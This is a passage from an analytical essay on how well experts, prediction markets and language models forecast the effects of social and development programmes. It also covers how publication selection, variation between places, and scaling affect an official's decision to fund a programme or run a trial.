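The journals' figure may be less misleading than it looks, for two reasons. Selection may favour nudges that really are better as well as lucky ones, which DellaVigna and Linos accept they cannot rule out. *Scaling Nudges* (2025), which analyses 123 nudge trials and two large vaccination experiments, offers a different explanation. Nudges had smaller effects when people had little motivation to begin with, and when researchers measured the outcome broadly enough to capture people switching between activities. If so, some of the journals'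 larger effects were accurate for the people and outcomes studied. But DellaVigna and Linos found that the large trials in the journals had effects of only about 1 point, much like the government ones, which is what selection would produce.

Forecasters seem to have based their expectations on the journals' figures. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people for the average effect in each group of trials, the mean answers were 8 points for the journals and 5.8 for the nudge units. A language model trained on the same papers could make the same mistake, forecasting journal results well but greatly overestimating the effect of a reminder letter that an official planned to send.

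### Whether people can tell which results will hold

If experts could predict which results would fail to replicate, researchers could remove those results from a scoring set without repeating every study. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) tested whether experts could do this for 44 psychology studies that other teams were about to repeat. They gave each participant $100 to trade contracts that paid $1 if a study replicated and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 70 cents meant roughly a 70% chance of replication.

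Of the 41 replications completed at the time, 16 succeeded. The final market prices were on the right side of 50% for 29 of them, or 71%. Predicting failure every time would have been right 61% of the time, so the market's advantage over that rule could be due to chance. The prices were still informative, because a study priced 10 points higher was about 10 points more likely to replicate. But they were too high overall, averaging 55% when 39% of the studies replicated.

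*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined this project with three similar ones, including the economics replications. Across 103 findings, of which about half replicated, the markets were right 73% of the time and surveys of the same traders 66%. This is much stronger evidence that researchers, as a group, can partly predict which results will hold. The markets were again too optimistic, giving findings a 63% chance of replicating on average. Individuals did worse. Bowen scored the psychologists in the 2015 project one at a time and found that their probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.31, worse than the 0.25 from giving every study a 50% chance.

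Dreber and colleagues also used the prices to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true. The median was 9% before the original study, 56% after it was published, and 98% after a successful replication. A significant result can leave this much doubt when most of the hypotheses tested are false. If 90 of 1,000 hypotheses are true, and studies detect 80% of the true ones and wrongly find significant effects for 5% of the others, they produce 72 correct findings and about 46 false ones, so 61% of the significant findings are correct. These percentages are only a loose guide for policy, because the effects of social programmes usually vary in size rather than being simply true or false.

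Much of this information may be available without experts. In the economics replications, Camerer and colleagues found that success was more strongly related to the original p-value and sample size than to market prices. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) estimates that a finding in experimental economics has about a 25% chance of replicating if its p-value is 0.05, and a 40% chance if its p-value is 0.01. *Empirical Bayes learning from selectively reported confidence intervals* (2025) also estimates about 25% for results that barely reach significance.

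These estimates do not depend on how strongly journals prefer significant results, if journals select only on the p-value. That preference changes how many published findings have each p-value, but not how reliable the findings with a given p-value are. If editors also favour surprising effects, the chances could be lower.

SCORE then collected human forecasts for 3,000 papers, using prediction markets in one project and structured group discussion in another. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability* checked the forecasts against 37 replications. Both methods ranked a finding that replicated above one that failed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The New York Times (2026) reports a similar success rate, about three quarters, on 132 replications.

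### Whether models recognise a failure or judge a design

A language model can predict a failed replication because it has read about the failure. For example, a TED talk made "power posing" famous, the claim that standing in a confident posture for a minute brings lasting benefits, but later research found no such benefits. A model's warning about power posing is useful to an official, but it isn't evidence that the model could spot the weaknesses in a new trial that nobody has repeated. The same applies to the 18 economics experiments, whose replication results have been public since 2016.

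In *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) had four models simulate the participants in 14 studies that other researchers had already repeated, then checked whether the simulated effects supported the original findings. The models may have remembered the published results. The best model, Mistral 7B, had an F1 score of 77%. F1 combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of real positives that it finds. Nine of the 14 studies had replicated, so calling every study replicable would give an F1 of 78% if successful replications count as the positives. The sample is too small to show much about the models' memory or judgment.

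Replications not yet published provide a better test. SCORE funded three automated systems, which used methods such as markets populated by bots and statistical models of a paper's features. Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) report in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* that all three failed to distinguish replicable claims from the rest. Their developers designed them to predict human experts' judgments, and they were not general language models like the leading ones of 2026.

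The Center for Open Science's newer *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) allowed any automated method, including language models. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and, where available, the effect size and p-value, and estimated the probability that the claim would replicate. The first round's replication results were still unpublished, so they could not have been in a model's training data. The table gives the Center's reported results for all three rounds. A team "beat 50–50" if its best set of forecasts had a mean squared error below 0.25, the score from giving every claim a 50% chance.

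| Round | Claims | Teams that beat 50–50 | Replication rate, top fifth of forecasts | Replication rate, bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points above the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Before the second round, teams received the first round's outcomes as training data. According to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%, still below the human forecasters' accuracy on other sets of claims.

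The third round used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project, and many teams did worse. Only 46% of these claims replicated, compared with 55% in the second round, and the most confident forecasts were far too confident. Some of what the teams had learned may have been specific to SCORE, although 41 claims are too few to be sure. The count of successful teams is also slightly inflated, because it uses each team's best set of forecasts, chosen after the results were known.

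Keeping the outcomes secret rules out simple recall, but it doesn't show that a model can judge a study's design. Since the teams often had the p-value, a system could have done fairly well by trusting small p-values alone. The organisers could test this by adding a baseline that uses only the p-value and sample size. They could also give a model two versions of the same study description, one with a careful design and one with a serious flaw, and check whether its forecast changes.

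A model can use both recall and judgment, as in Fezzi's study of cancer trials. A model that forecasts replications might likewise remember famous failures and also have some skill at judging new studies, so researchers should report its accuracy on famous failures and new studies separately.

### Scoring against an uncertain truth

Neither people nor models can reliably pick out faulty results, so researchers have to account for them when choosing and scoring trials. The best trials for scoring are pre-registered and report every planned outcome, since a team can register ten outcomes and publish only three. Where the data are public, researchers can also check that the reported estimate follows from them. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* found that language models could help with such checks in a set of 180 published studies. These checks would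 catch mistakes in the analysis but not unreported trials.

The pooled estimate from several trials of the same programme is usually a better target than any single result, but pooling does not remove a bias that the trials share. In the training example, suppose researchers follow up each published trial with a replication whose standard error is half as large. Weighting the two by their precision gives an average of 0.12 SD, while the replications alone average the correct 0.10. Tyner and colleagues caution that combined estimates may be useful only when it is safe to assume that nobody selected the original trials for their results. Researchers should therefore include unpublished trials in the pool or, if they can't find them, use the replications alone.

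Often there is no replication, and the true effect remains uncertain. Researchers can then score a forecast against a range of plausible effects instead of a single number. They estimate the range from the trial, from similar programmes and from what they know about selection. If it has a mean of *m* and a standard deviation of *s*, then for a forecast *f*

expected squared error = (f − m)² + s²

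Suppose the estimate of the true effect has a mean *m* of 0.10 SD and a standard deviation *s* of 0.05. A forecast of 0.10 then has an expected squared error of 0.0025, the lowest anyone could achieve with the available evidence. Forecasts of 0 and 0.20 both have an expected squared error of 0.0125, although the forecast of 0.20 would have won if the target were the published effect of 0.20. This method doesn't require subtracting the squared standard error, because *m* and *s* already allow for the trial's chance error.

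Bowen calculated a similar limit for the psychology replications. Even the best possible forecaster who had seen the experimental results would have an expected score of 0.16, because the results do not show the true effects exactly. The 50–50 forecast scored 0.25, so the largest possible improvement was 0.09. The Center for Open Science wants automated forecasts to score consistently below 0.20 before people rely on them. If the same limit applied to its claims, meeting that target would require more than half of the possible improvement.

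The weak point of this method is *m*, which depends on assumptions about unpublished trials. Even with 26 journal papers, DellaVigna and Linos got a corrected average that could plausibly be anywhere from about 0 to 7 points. Researchers should score the models several times, assuming weak, moderate and strong publication selection. If the ranking changes, the published trials cannot show which model is better.

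### Whether registered trials avoid the problem

Selection should affect Vivalt's sample much less than the journal literature. Most of her results came from recently released papers, many of which journals had not yet had the chance to reject, and the research teams had pre-registered their studies. As far as DellaVigna and Linos could tell, none of the 26 journal papers in their comparison was pre-registered. Vivalt's 36 papers also supplied an average of about 40 questions each, so they must have reported many outcomes besides their main findings. Experiments may also be less prone to selection in general. Camerer and colleagues cite an analysis of 50,000 p-values from economics journals that found suspiciously few just short of significance, but the shortage was smaller among laboratory and field experiments.

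Selective publication also biases estimates less when trials are large. Of the nudge units' 126 trials, 16 became academic papers, and statistically significant results were overrepresented among those 16. DellaVigna and Linos found that this selection caused much less bias than it did in the other journal papers, because the trials were so large that chance could not inflate their estimates by much.

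Working papers avoid only the selection by journals. A team that finds no effect may take longer to finish a paper or never write one, and Vivalt could include only studies whose findings had appeared. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that a trial without significant results had a tenth of the usual chance of publication, but this estimate covers decisions by both researchers and journals, so it doesn't show how much selection would remain without journals.

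Any remaining selection would make the models look better calibrated than they are. If selection had inflated all the reported results by a tenth, Astra's slope of 0.86 would be about 0.78 against the true effects. Vivalt could use her standard errors to check for a jump in the number of results just above the significance threshold, as DellaVigna and Linos did. Researchers could also list every trial registered in a given year and follow each until it reported its results or was abandoned.

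## Effects that differ between people and places

An accurate trial result can still be a poor guide to what the same programme would do elsewhere. A trial in Kenya found that treating children for intestinal worms was one of the most cost-effective ways to improve their health and education. But flooding linked to El Niño had raised hookworm infection in the study villages, possibly to two or three times its usual rate, according to the notes to a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Eva Vivalt on Evidence-Based Policy and Forecasting Social Science* (2021). A model that forecast the Kenyan result perfectly could have overestimated the pills' effect in a normal year, when fewer children had worms.

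### The average effect and the effect in the next place

Effects vary between places for many reasons, such as how common the problem is, who runs the programme and what help people already get. Researchers measure this with the between-site standard deviation, written τ (the Greek letter tau), which is the spread of the true effects from one site to another. They can't observe τ directly, because chance error also makes trial results differ, but the two sources of variation add up in a simple way:

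variance of the results = τ² + squared standard error

If the results of many trials have a standard deviation of 0.144 SD, and each trial has a standard error of 0.08 SD, then τ² is 0.144² − 0.08², so τ is about 0.12 SD.

Say that trials of a training course give an average effect of 0.10 SD, and that the standard error of this average is 0.03. An official in a town that had no trial has to allow for uncertainty about the average and for the difference between towns:

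uncertainty about the next site = √(0.03² + 0.12²) = 0.124

| Quantity | Standard deviation of the uncertainty | 95% range | Chance that it is below zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect across sites | 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.16 | Under 0.1% |
| True effect at the next site | 0.124 | −0.14 to 0.34 | 21% |
| Result of a new trial there, with a standard error of 0.08 | 0.147 | −0.19 to 0.39 | 25% |

The advice that the course works is therefore sound on average, but the course has a one in five chance of doing harm in this official's town. If the official needs an effect of at least 0.05 SD to justify the cost, the chance of falling short is 34%.

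More trials in other towns would barely narrow the range of effects expected in the next town. Four times as many trials would halve the standard error of the average effect, but the range for the next town would still be −0.14 to 0.34. To narrow it much further, researchers have to find out why the effect varies or run a trial in that town.

The 21% figure is based on the assumption that the effects follow a bell curve. The newer trials that Vivalt used to test language models had few negative results and a long tail of large positive ones. If effects vary between towns in the same way, the course would harm fewer towns but achieve very little in many others.

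The value of τ also determines how much an official should trust a local trial that disagrees with the average. The best estimate for the town is a weighted average of the two, and if the overall average is well known, the local result gets a weight of

τ² ÷ (τ² + squared standard error of the local trial)

If the local trial found no effect and had a standard error of 0.08, its weight would be 0.69 and the best estimate would be 0.03 SD. If τ were only 0.03, the weight would be 0.12 and the best estimate would be 0.09 SD, because the local result would more likely be due to chance.

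### How much development programmes vary

Vivalt (2020), in *How Much Can We Generalize From Impact Evaluations?*, measured how much effects varied across 635 evaluations of 20 types of development programme. In slides on the project, Vivalt (2019) lists the programmes, which include school meals, microfinance and mobile phone reminders, and counts 474 randomized trials among the evaluations. The evaluations contained 15,024 estimates, according to Collins's *Generalisability*, a chapter of an online guide to trial design.

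Vivalt grouped results by programme and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment, and calculated how well the other studies in a group would predict the result of a similar study. For the median group, the prediction had the right sign 61% of the time. The typical error was 2.49 times the average effect. One study's confidence interval contained the average result of a similar study only 53% of the time.

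The effect of the training course in the table is more predictable than this. A prediction would have the right sign 79% of the time, and its typical error would be 1.2 times the average effect.

When a programme's average effect is close to zero, a wrong sign may mean a tiny loss instead of a tiny gain. Hear This Idea is therefore too pessimistic when it interprets the 61% to mean that a programme that looks good ends up hurting people almost 40% of the time. The ratio of 2.49 can also make small errors look important. An error of 0.05 SD is two and a half times an average effect of 0.02 SD, but it may not matter much to anyone.

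Some programmes were much more predictable than others. In the 2019 analysis, which was slightly more favourable overall, only a few pairings of programme and outcome had at least a 90% chance of a correct prediction of the effect's sign. They included bed nets and malaria, and conditional cash transfers and school enrolment. Conditional cash transfers pay families on conditions such as keeping their children in school. For most outcomes of microfinance and financial literacy training, the chance was only slightly better than 50%.

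Programmes with larger average effects also tended to vary more, which made a large average less reassuring. The chance of a correct sign was 69% among the 14 groups in the lowest third for both average effect and variation, and 66% among the 13 groups in the highest third for both.

### What explains the variation

Programmes run by governments had smaller effects than those run by academics or charities, even after Vivalt adjusted for sample size. The difference was about 0.06 SD in the regressions in the 2019 slides. If the average of 0.10 SD in the training example came entirely from courses run by charities, an official planning a government course might do better to expect 0.04 SD. But governments may choose different programmes or serve different people, which may explain part of the gap.

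Vivalt also looked for the single study characteristic that best explained the variation within each group. Accounting for this characteristic reduced τ² by about two thirds for the effect of deworming on children's weight, but by only 6% for the effect of conditional cash transfers on school attendance. Across all groups, the reduction was about 10% at the median and 20% on average. In the training example, reducing τ² by 20% would lower the chance of harm only from 21% to 18%.

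Even these figures may be too high, because Vivalt picked the best characteristic for each group after seeing the results. Many groups had few studies (the deworming example had nine), and with so few, some characteristic will often match the results by luck. But many details of the programmes and participants were recorded too rarely to use, so better records might explain more.

### Past trials as a rival to the model

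An official who wants to know what a cash transfer will do could average the results of earlier trials instead of asking a language model. In her 2026 forecasting paper, Vivalt used the 2020 data to estimate how accurate this would be. For each of the 47 combinations of programme and outcome with at least three studies, she left out one study at a time and predicted its result from the others.

| Forecast | Median error (SD) | Mean error (SD) | MSE |
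|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other studies of the same programme, 2020 data | 0.093 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| GPT-6 Astra, newest papers | 0.053 | 0.098 | 0.021 |

Astra's errors are much smaller, but effects in the older studies were larger, which left more room for error. When Vivalt rescaled those effects to match the size of the effects in the newest papers, the MSE of the averages fell from 0.095 to 0.035. Astra's MSE was still 40% lower, but the difference was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.116).

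Skill measures improvement over predicting zero, so it accounts for the size of the effects. The rescaled figures imply that the averages of past studies of the same programme elsewhere had a skill of about 0.12, compared with 0.47 for Astra. By this measure, the past studies were surprisingly little help.

Astra was also given a detailed description of each trial, while the averages did not account for where a study took place or how its programme differed from the others. An expert could adjust the averages for such details, but to match Astra, the adjustments would have to remove at least 40% of the between-study variance (τ²), twice what the best single characteristic removed on average. Vivalt considers this suggestive evidence in the models' favour but stresses that the samples differ.

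The older data test whether someone can predict how a familiar programme will do in a new place, whereas the newer papers mostly cover different programmes. Astra could therefore do well on the newer papers by knowing that tutoring usually has larger effects than information campaigns, without knowing whether tutoring works better in Chicago or Freetown. To test directly whether a model can predict differences between places, researchers could choose a programme with dozens of past trials and have the model forecast each new trial twice, with and without details of the location. They could then compare both forecasts with the average of the earlier trials.

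### Who gains most from a programme

Effects differ between people as well as places. If a course raises employment by 4 percentage points for women and 1 point for men, statisticians call the 3-point difference an interaction between the course and the participant's sex. An official with more applicants than openings needs to predict such differences to decide whom to admit.

Trials measure differences in effect between groups much less precisely than average effects. If the average effect has a standard error of 0.03 SD, the standard error is about 0.042 SD for the effect in each half of the sample and 0.06 SD for the difference between the halves. The trial could easily detect an average effect of 0.10 SD but would probably miss a difference of 0.05 SD between men and women. Detecting that difference as reliably as the average effect would take 16 times as many people.

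Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 published psychology experiments. It reproduced 76% of 618 main effects but only 47% of 138 interactions. A later version of the study, with 156 experiments and three models, reproduced 46% to 63% of interactions. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) found a wider gap in research on media effects. Its simulated participants reproduced 84 of 111 main effects (76%) but only 27% of interactions.

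A simulation that always produced a significant interaction in a random direction would match about half of the significant interactions in the original studies. GPT-4's 47% match rate is therefore weak evidence that it could predict who would respond more.

The failures may not be entirely due to the models, since interactions also replicate less often than main effects when researchers repeat experiments with people. Some of the published interactions that GPT-4 failed to reproduce were probably never real. Many of the interactions it failed to reproduce were also between two features of an experiment, such as the wording of a message and who sent it, rather than differences between kinds of people.

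Zhu and colleagues tested whether treatment effects in their foreign-policy experiments varied with respondents' characteristics, such as demographics and personality, in 108 combinations of effect and characteristic. GPT-4o's simulated respondents agreed with the human ones in 91 combinations (84%), and in all 91 neither group showed a significant difference. The human respondents showed six significant differences, none of which the simulation reproduced, and the simulation showed 11 that were absent in the human respondents. Always predicting no difference would have matched the human results in 102 of the 108 combinations.

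This is not convincing evidence of failure either. With 108 tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance would produce about five significant results, so the six differences found among people may not have been real. A fair test needs a trial large enough to show that some people gain more than others.

No 2026 test of direct forecasts appears to score subgroup effects separately. Vivalt's questions include some about subgroups, but her results combine them with all the others. Even a low average error on subgroup questions would not show that a model can predict how effects differ between groups. If the true effects are 0.08 SD for men and 0.12 SD for women, a model that forecasts 0.10 SD for both is off by only 0.02 SD for each, but its forecasts don't help an official choose between the two groups. Researchers need to score the forecast of the difference between groups.

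### How to test a rule for choosing people

Nobody can observe how much one person gained from a course, because that person either took it or did not. In *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, Gao, Han and Liang (2026) describe a way to score forecasts for individuals anyway. When a lottery gives each applicant a 50% chance of a place, researchers multiply each winner's outcome by 2 and each loser's by −2. A winner who earns $20,000 gets a value of $40,000, and a loser who earns $18,000 gets −$36,000. The average of the two values is $2,000, which is the difference in earnings. The individual values are meaningless by themselves, but among many people of the same type they average out to the effect for that type, so researchers can compare them with a model's forecasts.

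Gao and colleagues propose expressing a model's accuracy as an equivalent sample size, the number of people whose data a standard statistical method would need to predict equally well. They have not applied this measure to treatment effects, but they used it to test how well GPT-4 predicted facts about people in a long-running US household survey. The equivalent sample size was at least 590 people for home ownership but could be as low as 17 for hourly wages, and GPT-4's knowledge had no detectable value for predicting smoking. The wage result is discouraging for advice about job training, although predicting what people earn is a different task from predicting how much a course would add.

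A model that accurately predicts who will stay unemployed can identify the people most in need of a job, but a course may help others more. Choosing participants by predicted need can therefore lead to bad targeting. For example, 2,000 people might apply for 1,000 places. Half of them would gain $2,500 a year from the course, and the other half would lose $500 because it keeps them from looking for work. Choosing by lottery would give an average gain of $1,000 per participant. Filling three quarters of the places with people from the first group would raise the average to $1,750.

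Researchers could test a model's rule for choosing applicants on a finished trial without enrolling anyone new. They would give the model the applicants' details, have it mark those it would choose, and compare the winners and losers of the original lottery among the marked applicants. This comparison is fair because the lottery also decided who got a place within the marked group. If the effect in this group is larger than among all applicants, the rule works. The trial should be one the model has not seen, and the rule should also beat a simple one, such as giving priority to the applicants who have been unemployed longest.

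### Forecasts for poorer countries

Models learn mostly from text written in rich countries with good internet access, so their forecasts may be worse elsewhere. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) found that models made larger errors in countries with lower incomes and less internet access. Depending on the model, income explained 11% to 27% of the variation in error between countries. *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) found that models underestimated how much life satisfaction differs between countries and misjudged it in poorer ones.

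Neither study measured treatment effects, and a model that misjudges how satisfied people are can still correctly forecast what a programme will change. Li and Ji compared errors in predicted treatment effects between countries, but they used small, older models and a survey experiment. There is less evidence from field trials. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 was less accurate on published field experiments from non-Western settings. Batistoni and colleagues used vaccination trials in Ghana and Sweden, but the trials differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the country.

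Vivalt's sample includes trials in Kenya, India, Sierra Leone and Peru, but she does not report accuracy by country or income level. Such a comparison would be imprecise with only 36 papers, but it would become more useful as new trials are added, especially for governments with few local studies.

### From a trial to a full programme

Even in the same place, a programme can change when a government expands it. Class-size reduction is a well-documented example. Tennessee randomly assigned almost 12,000 young pupils to classes of different sizes in a $12 million experiment. Pupils in smaller classes scored higher on tests and later earned more. California then spent about $1 billion on reducing class sizes.

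California's programme created demand for around 25,000 new teachers. According to Hear This Idea, schools hired many less qualified ones, and experienced teachers moved to new posts in affluent areas. The results were much less impressive than in Tennessee. Having a teacher with one year of experience instead of two could cancel out most of the benefit of having ten fewer pupils in a class. California had no lottery, so its estimates are less secure than Tennessee's. But the Tennessee trial could not have revealed the problem, because it was too small to cause a shortage of teachers.

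A model could accurately forecast the Tennessee result from a description of the classes and pupils. To advise California, it would also have to predict who would apply for 25,000 jobs and which schools they would leave. An official asking for a forecast should therefore describe the full programme, including how many staff it needs and where they will come from.

The same programme can have different effects depending on who runs it. In Kenya, researchers tested hiring extra teachers on short contracts. Pupils benefited when a charity ran the scheme, but it had no effect when the government did.

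A larger programme also has larger effects on people outside it. Suppose a training course for 1,000 people leads to 25 more of them having jobs, but ten of those jobs would otherwise have gone to people outside the trial. The trial would correctly measure a gain of 2.5 percentage points for trainees, but total employment would rise by only 15 people. If the ten people who missed out on jobs were in the control group instead, the trial would overstate the trainees' gain, because the course would have lowered employment in the control group. Researchers can measure these losses by randomly assigning whole towns to the programme and following everyone who is looking for work.

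The value of a skill can also fall as more people acquire it. Italy rapidly expanded university places in science and engineering from 1961. According to research that Hear This Idea describes, the expansion lowered the returns to those degrees so much that some of the additional students earned no more than they would have without one. A national programme that trained hundreds of thousands of people in IT support could have the same problem, even if the training had raised pay in every small trial.

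A forecast that is accurate for a programme's first year may be wrong for its fifth. The retraining courses in the Anthropic review cost about $13,000 per offer and raised earnings by about $1,000 a year. If that gain shrank by 20% each year, it would add up to only $5,000 over a lifetime. Ignoring discounting, the extra earnings would eventually cover the cost only if the gain shrank by less than about 8% a year. Vivalt's questions include effects measured at different times after a programme, so researchers could check whether models forecast later effects as accurately as early ones. An official can ask a model for both forecasts, but most trials end too soon to test the later one.

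## When to delegate a policy judgment to AI

Officials usually have to decide on a programme before anyone has tested it locally or measured its later effects. An official with a model's forecast can act on it, ask experts for their own forecasts, run a trial, or wait. Acting on the forecast is the cheapest option, and it is the right one when more information would probably not change the decision or would cost more than the mistakes it prevented.

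### What a trial is worth

Suppose a model forecasts that a programme will improve an outcome by 0.10 SD, and the standard deviation of its uncertainty about the true effect is also 0.10 SD. The programme costs $60 per person, and the government values an improvement of one SD at $1,000 per person. The expected benefit is $100 per person, or $40 after costs. The programme breaks even at an effect of 0.06 SD. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the programme has a 34% chance of losing money.

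Without more information, the official should fund the programme, because the expected gain is positive. A trial is valuable only if it could change that decision. If it revealed the true effect exactly, the official would cancel the programme in the 34% of cases where it loses money, avoiding an average loss of $67 per person. Averaged over all cases, that is worth about $23 per person. The general formula is

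value per person = σ × [φ(z) − z × (1 − Φ(z))]

Here σ is the uncertainty about the gain, in dollars ($100), and *z* is the expected gain divided by σ (0.4). The height of the bell curve at *z*, φ(z), is 0.368, and the share of its area to the right of *z* is 0.345. A perfectly informative $2 million trial would pay for itself if the programme was going to reach more than about 87,000 people.

Real trials have chance error, which makes them less valuable. If a source of information has a standard error of *s* dollars, the formula still works with σ²/√(σ² + s²) in place of σ. The table applies this version to the same programme, with two equal groups in each trial.

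| What the official learns | Standard error (SD) | Value per person | Value for 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined forecast of an expert panel | 0.20 | $4.50 | $0.45 million |
| Result of a trial with 400 people | 0.10 | $12.60 | $1.26 million |
| Result of a trial with 1,600 people | 0.05 | $19.20 | $1.92 million |
| The exact effect | 0 | $23.00 | $2.30 million |

The 400-person trial provides more than half the value of knowing the exact effect. But if the true effect were 0.10 SD, the trial would produce a statistically significant result only 17% of the time. An official who ignored every non-significant result would lose most of the trial's value.

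Asking experts first also looks worthwhile, since a survey of experts costs far less than $450,000. But the $450,000 figure assumes that the official has corrected for the experts' usual optimism and that their errors are unrelated to the model's. If the same misleading studies influenced both the experts and the model, the survey adds much less.

A trial is most valuable when the forecast is close to the break-even point. If the model had forecast 0.30 SD with the same uncertainty, knowing the true effect would be worth only 27 cents per person, and the programme would have to reach more than seven million people to justify the $2 million trial. With a forecast of 0.06 SD, about 50,000 people would be enough.

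### Waiting or starting now

A trial also takes time. Say the programme would serve 50,000 people a year for ten years, and a trial with 1,600 people would take two years and cost $2 million. If the official delays the programme until the results arrive, about 100,000 people miss an expected gain of $40 each, or $4 million in total. The trial's results are worth about $7.7 million for the 400,000 people in the remaining eight years. After subtracting the missed gain and the cost of the trial, waiting for the results is about $1.7 million better than funding the programme without a trial.

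The official could instead start the programme immediately and use a lottery to choose 800 people who will not receive it. The missed gain is then only $32,000, and the advantage over having no trial rises to $5.6 million. This assumes the government would end a programme that failed, but staff and participants may well fight to keep it. If there were only a 50% chance that a bad result would end the programme, the information would be worth half as much, and the advantage would fall to about $1.8 million.

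Waiting without running a trial costs an expected $2 million a year in this example. Waiting can still make sense if another government will soon publish results for a similar programme and population.

### When the interval is wrong

An overconfident forecast can lead an official to cancel a trial that was worth running. Suppose the model in the example gives an uncertainty of 0.05 SD when the correct figure is 0.10. Its 80% interval runs from 0.04 to 0.16 SD instead of from −0.03 to 0.23, and contains the true effect only 48% of the time. The official would calculate that knowing the true effect was worth $6 per person, so the $2 million trial would seem to cover its cost only if the programme reached at least 333,000 people. For a programme reaching 200,000, the official would cancel the trial because it appeared to be worth $1.2 million, when its real value is $4.6 million.

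Smaller errors matter too. GPT-5.1's 80% intervals contained 65% of the results in Vivalt's study. If its intervals for true effects were too narrow by the same factor, the apparent break-even point would be about 148,000 people instead of 87,000. The newer models' intervals had roughly the right coverage, but they include the chance error of the trial being forecast, which an official should remove before using the formula. If the stated uncertainty is 0.10 SD and the trial's standard error is 0.05 SD, the uncertainty about the true effect is √(0.10² − 0.05²), or about 0.087 SD.

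An official who already has one trial can decide without relying on the model's interval. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) starts from that trial's estimate and standard error and considers three choices: adopting the programme, rejecting it, or paying for a follow-up study. It finds the rule with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is the expected loss compared with the choice someone would make if they knew the true effect. The paper uses this to calculate an "A-value", the highest price at which the follow-up is still worth running.

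The paper applies the method to 42 evaluations of unconditional cash transfers, assuming a $10 million rollout whose benefits last a year. The median A-value is about $3,500, but the mean is $310,000 because a few follow-ups would be extremely valuable. If each follow-up cost $500,000, only three of the 42 programmes would merit one. The method leaves out the benefits people miss while they wait for a follow-up, and it does not use forecasts, which is wasteful if the forecasts are good. The method is still a sensible check when an official has no evidence about how reliable a model's intervals are.

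Researchers can also make a trial more useful by designing it around the decision. *Experimental Design for Policy Choice* (2026) shows how to use a first wave of data to plan a second wave that best distinguishes between the available policies. Applied to the choice of subsidies in Progresa, a Mexican cash-transfer programme, this design reduced estimated regret by up to 70% compared with the original experiment.

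### Arguments about relying on forecasts

Vivalt argues that forecasts only have to beat the judgment they replace. That judgment can be poor, as when the behavioural scientists did worse than a forecast of no effect. She would direct trials to questions on which the models are uncertain and an answer could change a policy. Trials are also most valuable on these questions according to the calculation above. She also asks what researchers gain from studies that only slightly change what a model would have predicted.

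Batistoni and colleagues reply, in effect, that accuracy averaged across many studies "offers little guidance" on whether to trust a prediction about one intervention in one population. Vivalt's results partly support them. In 16 cases, a model's mean squared error for a single paper was above 0.10, a typical miss of more than 0.3 SD. An official cannot know in advance whether a model will miss this badly on a given programme, although a wide interval around the prediction is some warning. The objection also applies to human advisers, and even their average accuracy is seldom known. It is strongest for programmes unlike any on which the models have been tested, and Vivalt's sample included no retraining courses.

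Another concern is that many governments might use the same model. Suppose 50 states are considering the programme in the example. If each asks a different adviser and the advisers' errors are independent, some states will adopt it and others will not, and comparing them later may reveal who was right. If they all ask the same model, they will probably get nearly the same answer, since repeating a request barely changes a forecast. All 50 could then make the same mistake, and there would be no state that chose differently to compare them with.

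But one trial could also correct the mistake for everyone. Knowing the true effect is worth about $460,000 to a single state with 20,000 eligible people, far too little to justify a $2 million trial, but it is worth $23 million to 50 such states together. The states would have to agree to share the cost. The trial also would not show how the effect varied between states, so there could still be a real chance of harm in a given state even if the average effect were positive.

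Better forecasts would not settle how much the benefit is worth. In the example, $1,000 per SD is a value judgment. A minister who valued the benefit at $500 per SD would need an effect of 0.12 SD to break even, and should reject the programme on the same forecast. *When Politicians Mistake AI Hype for Strategy* (Tavares, 2025) criticises the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, for using ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy, and argues that voters expect leaders to make such judgments themselves. A second opinion about an effect seems harmless if the leader openly decides what the effect is worth. But voters cannot remove a chatbot from office, and one that answers "Should we fund this?" has to assume a value for the benefit, often without stating it.

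Choosing a trial over a forecast also involves judgment. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) points out that even an ideal randomized experiment has no inherent advantage in predicting effects outside the population studied, and criticises a "widespread reluctance" among researchers to face uncertainty in policy analysis. Even when a trial's result is precise, an official still has to decide how far to apply it to a different population and how much risk to accept in applying it.

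### Measuring effects without a control group

Officials who already run a programme may also be able to estimate its effects without a randomized trial. According to Chetty and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 job training programmes in the United States have had one. They estimate effects by building a statistical "digital twin" of each trainee, a prediction of what that person would have earned without the training.

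The predictions come from gradient-boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method, not from a language model. The researchers train the trees on people who never enrolled in the programme, using their earnings over the previous five years, industry, age, family and neighbourhood. They then correct for the predictions' average error on similar people outside the programme. The underlying tax records cover 327 million adults.

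The researchers expected some bias, because motivated people are more likely to enrol and tax records do not measure motivation. They therefore used 37 randomized trials to measure its usual size. Each comparison used the same trainees and changed only the source of the "without training" figure.

| Source of the estimate | Typical error from bias | Total typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Digital twins | $1,717 | $2,073 |
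| Randomized trials | 0 | $2,126 |
| Older regression method, small survey-sized sample | $4,485 | Higher |

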